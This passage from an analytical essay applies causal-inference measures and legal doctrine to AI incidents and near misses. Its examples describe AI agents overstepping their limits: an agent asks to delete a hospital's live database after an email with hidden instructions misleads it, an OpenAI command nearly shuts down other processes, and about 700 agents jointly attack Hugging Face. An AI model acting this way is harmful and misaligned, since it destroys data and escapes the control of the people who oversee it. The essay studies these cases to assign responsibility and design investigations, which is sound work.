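The true figure could be higher, because the agent may also have avoided some losses that staff would have caused. If it avoided all 10 of those, none of its 40 losses would have happened with staff, and the probability of necessity is 1. Tian and Pearl (2013) proved in *Probabilities of Causation* that the range from 0.75 to 1 cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. If we assume that the agent never prevents a loss, which they call monotonicity, the probability is exactly 0.75. This assumption is doubtful for AI agents, which often do better than people at some parts of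 a task and worse at others.

Even the lower limit of 0.75 requires the comparison to be unconfounded, meaning that staff would have lost data just as often in the clean-ups that went to the agent as in those they did themselves. Suppose the hospital gives the agent the messier half of its databases. An experiment shows that staff would lose data in 3% of the messy ones, compared with 1% of the rest. The agent's 4% then has to be set against 3%:

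PN ≥ (0.04 − 0.03) / 0.04 = 0.25.

The difference between 75% and 25% comes entirely from how the hospital assigned the work. Tian and Pearl show that combining experiments with ordinary records can reveal more than either alone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of how the causes are connected can narrow the range further.

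### When the event has happened only once

A probability of 75% describes a typical loss in a group of similar cases. To apply such a figure to a single event, investigators first have to choose the group. They could compare the hospital's event with all clean-ups by agents, with clean-ups by this model, or with those in which the agent had read a mistaken guide. Each group may have a different rate, and narrower groups contain fewer cases. For an attack by 700 cooperating agents, there may be no comparable group.

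Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) explain in *Counterfactual harm* why more data would not completely solve the problem. The probability of necessity depends on what the same case would have produced both with X and without it, and nobody can observe both. Connecting the two requires a causal model, such as the hospital's equations. For a single event, investigators have to build that model from logs, permissions and settings, and use replays to estimate the parts that involve chance.

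Near misses raise another problem, because the formula assumes that the harm happened. Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency fits better. It is the probability that Y would have happened if X had, given that neither did:

PS = P(Y would be true if X were true | X and Y are both false).

The monitor did not fail that night, and the records were not lost. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the records would have been lost if the monitor had failed. If the reviewer misses 10% of such requests, that probability is 10%. It measures how much depended on the monitor, whereas the probability of necessity can be applied only after a loss.

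### Why measures of harm give zero for a near miss

Richens and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much harm an action caused. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. In symbols, U is how good an outcome is for the person:

harm = the average of max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome)).

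The average covers the outcomes the default might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Because of the "max", only cases where the person would have been better off under the default count as harm.

In one example, a disease kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% survive, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it. The second treatment therefore harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms none, a difference that can't be seen from survival rates alone.

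*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On this account, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and, by the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation, it caused this outcome instead of a better one.

Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm by comparison with a default action can hide real harm. Suppose the default is to follow the clinical guidelines, and a doctor follows them but the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. The measured harm is zero because the doctor took the default action. It would also be zero for an AI agent that destroyed data by following a hospital's standard procedure. Richens and colleagues have a more general version for cases with several causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that it leaves the choice of paths too open.

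In their own account, Beckers and colleagues leave the default level open. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed if the default is to receive one, as in the United States, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. They consider this flexibility a strength because it shows exactly where people disagree, but an investigator still has to decide which default to use.

Under both accounts, a near miss normally causes no harm. Under one, the difference is zero because the hospital still has its records, as it would if the agent had made no request. Under the other, the patients are no worse off than the default level, so the first requirement for harm is not met. The only possible harm under either is incidental, such as the time staff spent on the alert.

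To measure the harm that threatened, investigators have to change the barrier and leave the agent's action as it was.

| | Monitor works | Monitor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests the deletion | No loss (what happened) | 10% chance of losing the records |
| Agent makes no request | No loss | No loss |

When the monitor works, the agent's request makes no difference to the outcome. If the monitor fails while the request is in place, there is a 10% chance of losing the records. That chance is the threatened harm, and Richens and colleagues' formula for benefit would give the same figure for the value of the working monitor. If the monitor fails but the agent has made no request, the whole 10% risk disappears, which shows that the threat came from the agent.

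Whether an AI system's action would have caused a loss depends on which barriers investigators assume failed. If they assume that the reviewer failed too, the loss becomes certain, so a report should state which barriers it assumes failed. If no barrier worked and only luck prevented the loss, investigators have to ask what would have happened without the lucky circumstance. For the OpenAI command that timed out before it could shut down other processes, they would ask which processes it would have shut down with a few more seconds.

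### Dividing responsibility

Suppose the agent asked to delete the live database because an outsider had sent an email with hidden instructions. The user had told the agent to "clean up anything old" and look in the inbox for details. The hospital had given it permission to delete live databases. The model followed the instructions in the email. If the outsider, the user, the hospital or the model had acted differently, there would have been no dangerous request, so all four pass the but-for test, which gives no way to divide the responsibility among them.

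One way to calculate shares is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Investigators imagine that all four parties start from some baseline, such as good conduct, and then switch one party at a time to what it actually did. They do this in every possible order and average how much each party's switch adds to the danger. If the danger requires the actual conduct of all four, all of it appears at the last switch. Each party is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 25%.

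The choice of baseline can change these shares greatly. If most hospitals give their agents the same permission, this hospital's switch adds no danger when measured against common practice. If two-thirds of comparable models would also have followed the hidden instructions, this model's switch adds only a third of the danger when measured against those models, and only when it comes last.

| Party | All measured against good conduct | Hospital measured against common practice | Model measured against comparable models |
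|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 25% | 33% | 31% |
| User | 25% | 33% | 31% |
| Hospital (the deployer) | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| Model | 25% | 33% | 8% |

The facts are the same whichever comparison is used, but a hospital will prefer to be measured against other hospitals, and a supplier will prefer to have its model measured against other models. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that judgements about causes can be partly subjective without causation itself being wholly so. The hospital and the supplier could agree on every equation in the causal model and still disagree about who was responsible.

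Whether an AI system caused harm can also depend on which actions count as available to it. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. It steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less than the collision would have. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to take over, so it compares hitting the fence only with doing nothing and concludes that the car saved Bob from something worse. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved and avoided both. If alerting him counts as an option and Bob is right about his driving, the car left him worse off than an alert would have.

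Which omissions count as causes also depends on the baseline. In an example Halpern and Pearl discuss, Billy promises to water Suzy's plant while she is away but forgets, and the plant dies. Vladimir Putin did not water it either, but nobody blames him. Halpern and Pearl would leave the possibility of Putin watering it out of the model as too ridiculous to consider, although they think Suzy might reasonably be annoyed with a sister who had a key. Whether OpenAI's failure to run its chain-of-thought monitors contributed to the Hugging Face attack depends partly on whether the monitors would have raised an alarm in time and whether people could reasonably expect the company to run them.

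Lewis's *Causation as Influence* gives a reason to reject a supplier's argument that its model was not responsible because another would have done the same. Lewis describes a neuroscientist who is ready to take control of a man called Jones if Jones is about to do anything other than what the neuroscientist wants. Jones does what the neuroscientist wants on his own, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. Lewis holds that Jones is still responsible for what he did, even though he would have behaved the same way in any case. By this reasoning, the model that sent the request was a cause of the danger even if every other model would have sent it. The 8% in the table is based instead on how much a different model would have reduced the danger. The average reduction would have been a third, and the 8% is this model's quarter share of that third.

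When hundreds of agents act together, each agent's share of responsibility becomes tiny. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before one party's action would decide the outcome. In a vote won 6–5, each winning voter has a degree of 1. In a vote won 11–0, five others would first have to change sides, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

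About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose that any ten of them would have been enough. For one agent's participation to matter, 690 others would have had to stay out, so its degree of responsibility is 1/691. If the attack could not have happened without the internet connection that the agents used, the decision to leave that connection open has a degree of 1. These degrees are not shares of responsibility, so they do not add up to 1. A company therefore could not reduce its own responsibility by running more agents, even though each agent's degree would fall.

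None of these measures accounts for what each party knew. Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they believed beforehand. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. In the hospital, the attacker knew what the email was for and the user had no reason to suspect it, so they would deserve very different amounts of blame, although each has a 25% share when all four parties are measured against good conduct.

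## What the law asks for when the harm did not happen

Courts also have to divide responsibility among several parties, but usually only after someone has suffered damage. In a near miss the worst damage never occurred, so most claims would fail before a judge considered what caused the event. A few legal doctrines deal with danger itself, though some fit AI systems badly.

### Why negligence claims fail

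To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused them damage. The patients whose records came within 39 seconds of erasure might prove that the hospital was careless in the permissions it gave its agent, but the records survived, so the patients have no damage to claim for.

The US Supreme Court considered something close to a near miss in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). A credit agency's name-matching software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The agency had sent the false alerts about 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The Court held that the other 6,332 people could not sue for damages in federal court over the false alerts. It compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely.

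In the English case Rothwell (2007), the House of Lords likewise rejected claims from workers whose lungs had symptomless scars from asbestos. The scars showed that the workers had breathed in a dangerous substance, but neither the risk of a later disease nor their anxiety about it counted as damage.

Hugging Face is in a different position, because the July attack did damage it. Ordinary damages would cover the cost of the break-in, however close the attack came to something worse. American courts can also award punitive damages that reflect the greater danger. In TXO v. Alliance (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 for the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But a claimant must first prove that it suffered an actual injury and that the defendant's conduct was much worse than careless.

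### Attempt and reckless endangerment

Prosecutors can charge someone with attempting a crime that never took place, but it is hard to decide how close the person must have come to committing it. In People v. Rizzo (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man they expected to be carrying a payroll. Police arrested them during the search. New York's highest court overturned Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because attempt required "dangerous proximity to success", and the men had not found the person they planned to rob.

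This test is similar to asking how close an event came to causing harm. An agent that searched a power company's office network without finding a route to the grid's controls would be in Rizzo's position, but one that had already sent a shutdown command would meet the test. The Model Penal Code, which many US states follow, instead requires a "substantial step" that strongly confirms a criminal purpose. Searching for the victim can be enough, so Rizzo would probably have lost under that rule.

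Both tests also require intent, and it is legally unsettled whether an AI system can have any. A court cannot convict software, and an agent's written plan does not prove what its operator wanted. The law of attempt therefore applies to a person who tells an agent to attack a hospital, but not to the July attack, which nobody ordered.

Reckless endangerment fits better, because prosecutors need only prove that a person knowingly ignored a serious risk. Under the Model Penal Code, it is a crime to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. A manager who left an agent in control of drug pumps after repeated warnings could be guilty even if no patient was harmed. But the offence does not cover danger to data or money, so it would not apply to most break-ins by agents.

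Some courts also require the danger to have been real. In Commonwealth v. Trowbridge (1978), a Pennsylvania appeals court held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone did not by itself meet this requirement. A dangerous command that the receiving system would always have rejected is similar to the unloaded gun.

### Lost chances and added risks

In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor negligently told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the delay in treatment reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two, because he would probably not have survived ten years even with prompt treatment, and the majority refused to treat the lost chance itself as damage.

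The highest court in Massachusetts decided the opposite in Matsuyama v. Birnbaum (2008). A doctor had failed to detect a patient's stomach cancer when, by the jury's estimate, the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival. The jury valued the death at $875,000, and the family received that share of it:

0.375 × $875,000 = $328,125.

Loss of chance would not normally cover a near miss, although it resembles the probability of an AI catastrophe. Gregg's chance stayed lower after the doctor's mistake, but the hospital's records were in danger for only about ten minutes and were as safe as before once the administrator cancelled the erasure. The Massachusetts court also limited its ruling to medical malpractice and did not decide whether a patient could claim before the feared harm occurred.

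Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002) helps claimants who know they were harmed but not by whom. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, but nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held each employer liable because each had materially increased the risk. A court might extend this to a case where one of several companies' AI agents destroyed a database and no log showed whose agent did it. But English judges have kept this rule narrow, and the workers could rely on it only after they became ill.

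### Offences that need no harm

Safety regulation fits near misses best because lawmakers can prohibit a danger directly. In Britain, employers must protect the public from risks to health and safety as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum after inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in a cooling tower there. The prosecution had not shown that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, but the court held that the possibility of danger was enough. In such cases, the burden is on the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

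Some AI rules also allow fines when no harm has occurred. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties under the AI Act. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for not following its own published safety framework. This approach works only if somebody has foreseen the danger and written a rule for it.

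### When several parties contributed

Once there is damage, courts face the same puzzles as philosophers, such as the two agents whose simultaneous deletion commands both fail the but-for test. Under the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985, something is a cause if it was a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et of conditions that actually existed. The first agent's command, its permission and the lack of a backup were together sufficient to destroy the database. They would not have been sufficient without the command, so the command was a cause. The other agent's command was a cause for the same reason.

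The test identifies too many causes for a court to hold everyone responsible. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the chain between an earlier mistake and the harm. Unless the hospital had a duty to guard against that kind of interference, this principle may relieve it of responsibility for its careless permissions, because the outsider deliberately emailed hidden instructions to its agent.

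If an AI agent's choice counted as free and deliberate, it could break the chain of causation back to every human, and nobody would have to pay damages. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Giving the child the gun was careless because someone might be shot, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. If a company carelessly turned off a model's filters against biological weapons and the model then deleted a customer's files, that carelessness might not make the company liable for the lost files.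 If the company ran a poorly isolated hacking test and the model broke into someone else's system, the harm would fall much more clearly within the risk that made the test careless.

### Treating a doubled risk as proof

When a claimant has only statistics to show what caused the harm, many courts ask whether the defendant's conduct at least doubled the risk. If an agent loses data in 2% of clean-ups and staff lose it in 1%, half of the agent's losses are in excess of the staff rate. If the agent's rate is above 2%, any given loss is more likely than not to be one of these excess losses. In the Daubert litigation over a morning-sickness drug, an American appeals court in 1995 required proof that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

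The rule has odd results near the threshold. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 clean-ups in which staff would have lost data 10 times.

| Agent | Losses | Extra losses | Share that are extra | Losses the supplier pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 9 | 47% | 0 |
| Second | 21 | 11 | 52% | 21 |

The second agent caused only two more losses than the first, but its supplier pays for all 21, while the first agent's supplier pays for none.

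The epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued in 1999 that the rule also rests on a statistical error. Counting extra cases leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner because of the exposure. A substance can therefore harm more than half of the people who fall ill without doubling the number of cases. The calculation gives only a lower limit for the probability of necessity, so a result below 50% does not prove that the defendant probably did no harm.

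Judges have also objected to deciding one person's case from figures about a group, as several justices of the UK Supreme Court did in Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011). Replaying an AI event gives investigators evidence about the particular case. In the earlier example, the reruns started from what the agent had read that night, and the mistaken page tripled the rate at which it asked to delete the live database. That increase would satisfy the rule.

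### Who has to prove what

In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely than not to be true. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. These standards apply to the claim being made, and in a near miss that claim can be about the risk itself. If closeness was 18%, nobody could prove that the hospital would probably have lost its records, but a prosecutor with good enough evidence could prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was an 18% risk.

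English courts sometimes assess the chance that a hypothetical event would have happened. In Allied Maples (1995), solicitors had failed to warn a company about liabilities in a business it was buying. The company had to prove that it would probably have asked the seller for better terms, but only that there was a real chance the seller would have agreed. The court would then value that chance. The same approach would be sensible for outsiders' reactions to an AI event, although the company in Allied Maples had already lost money.

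Courts occasionally shift the burden of proof to the defendants. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. Since he could not show who had fired it, California's highest court required each hunter to prove that he had not. Two suppliers whose agents had both sent a damaging command might face the same requirement.

The side without the records is at a disadvantage. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, findings are hardest to get accepted in court when the investigators could see only a system's inputs and outputs. Even investigators with full access have to explain their methods to a judge.

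### Europe's new rules on evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts some of this burden. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless.

A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but two rules make this easier. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

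The court must also presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. In very complex cases, where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A company that keeps good transcripts can therefore defend itself better than one that has deleted them.

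The directive does not cover near misses, because only people who have suffered damage can claim under it. Damage includes injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the destruction of data, except data used for professional purposes. Even if the agent had erased the hospital's database, the hospital could not have claimed, though a patient who received the wrong treatment because the records were missing could have.

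In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover fault-based claims, including those against companies that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a hospital for carelessly setting its agent's permissions therefore still fall mainly under each country's own law.

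### When the records are lost

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies only if all of these are true:

- The party should have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or could anticipate one.
- It lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps.
- Nobody can restore the information or obtain it elsewhere.

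If the loss of records hurts the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, such as allowing the jury to hear about the loss. Severe penalties require a finding that the party that lost the records intended to deprive the other side of them. The judge can then tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party, or decide the whole case against it.

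The rule gives companies little reason to keep records of near misses. When nobody has suffered damage, a company may reasonably expect no lawsuit, and it then breaches no duty by routinely deleting records after 30 days. OpenAI took its agents' first message board offline six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so if the old messages are gone, Hugging Face would struggle to show that OpenAI should already have expected it to sue.

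### What the AI cases have settled

Walters v. OpenAI is the closest to a near miss among the cases covered in *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked, found that this was false and did not publish it, so Walters suffered no damage. That was part of the reason a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The chat record also helped the company because it included warnings that the answer might be unreliable.

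Most of the other cases concern deaths. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been using a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let the wrongful death claim and several others proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), which left that question unanswered.

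The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, accuses ChatGPT of coaching him, and each side can use the same chat history. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that the full history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Even a complete record of the conversations cannot establish whether he would have lived without them.

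Missing records are an issue in the case of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her estate says OpenAI declined to provide his full ChatGPT history, Fortune (2025) reported. The publicly available chats show him developing delusions but contain no specific conversation about killing her. A separate federal suit by Soelberg's estate can proceed alongside the state cases. The judge reasoned that what OpenAI had to warn about may depend on whether it knew of a risk of suicide or of harm to others, Daily Journal reported.

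A court in San Francisco is handling a group of California cases together. Lawyers described eight cases when they asked for this arrangement, and four of those include claims that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Proving that OpenAI broke a statute would help show carelessness, but the families would still have to prove causation. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation.

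None of these rulings sets a test for when a chatbot's words cause a person's act. Even a settled test might not help much with agents, because in these cases a person acted between the AI's output and the harm, whereas an agent can delete a database itself.

### What an accident investigator would ask

The lack of damage matters much less in an accident investigation than in a damages claim, because the investigator is trying to find out what to fix, while the court has to decide who pays.

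| | Court hearing a damages claim | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to begin | Someone has suffered damage and sues | An accident, or an event that nearly became one |
| Contributors considered | People and organisations with a legal duty | Anything that somebody could change |
| If the cause remains uncertain | The side with the burden of proof loses | The report can list several possible causes |
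| Result | Payment or no payment | Safety recommendations |

For the hospital, an investigator could recommend correcting the internal guide and requiring two people to approve deletions, without deciding whether the supplier or the hospital was more at fault.

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) describes the agency's task as determining probable causes and recommending ways to prevent future accidents. The agency cannot fine anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. International aviation rules require countries to investigate serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites this no-blame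 approach to near misses as a tested mechanism that could inform AI governance.

AI has no equivalent body. Ezell and colleagues want governments to require companies to keep and share incident data, and to develop the technical skill to investigate causes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals by others for a single outside body for audits or incident response, modelled partly on nuclear and aviation regulators.

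Members of both parties in the US Congress have proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). An earlier body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated major hacks but could not compel companies to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 and dismissed its members in January 2025.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a temporary commission of public and private members, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. The proposed commission would advise on the government's role in AI, so it would not replace a permanent investigator.

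A House bill from July 2026 comes closer to providing the evidence an investigator needs. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. PolicyRisk's *HR9477* (2026), a summary of what appears to be the same bill, adds that the department could issue subpoenas and fine companies up to $2 million per violation. Material that a company created only to prepare a report could not be used against it in court.

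That protection would encourage candour, but the same department would receive and investigate the reports, impose the fines and have the power to order a model's shutdown. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with punishment, and in American aviation three separate agencies handle investigation, confidential reporting and punishment. An AI investigator would probably need the bill's powers to preserve records and compel evidence, with the fines left to another agency.
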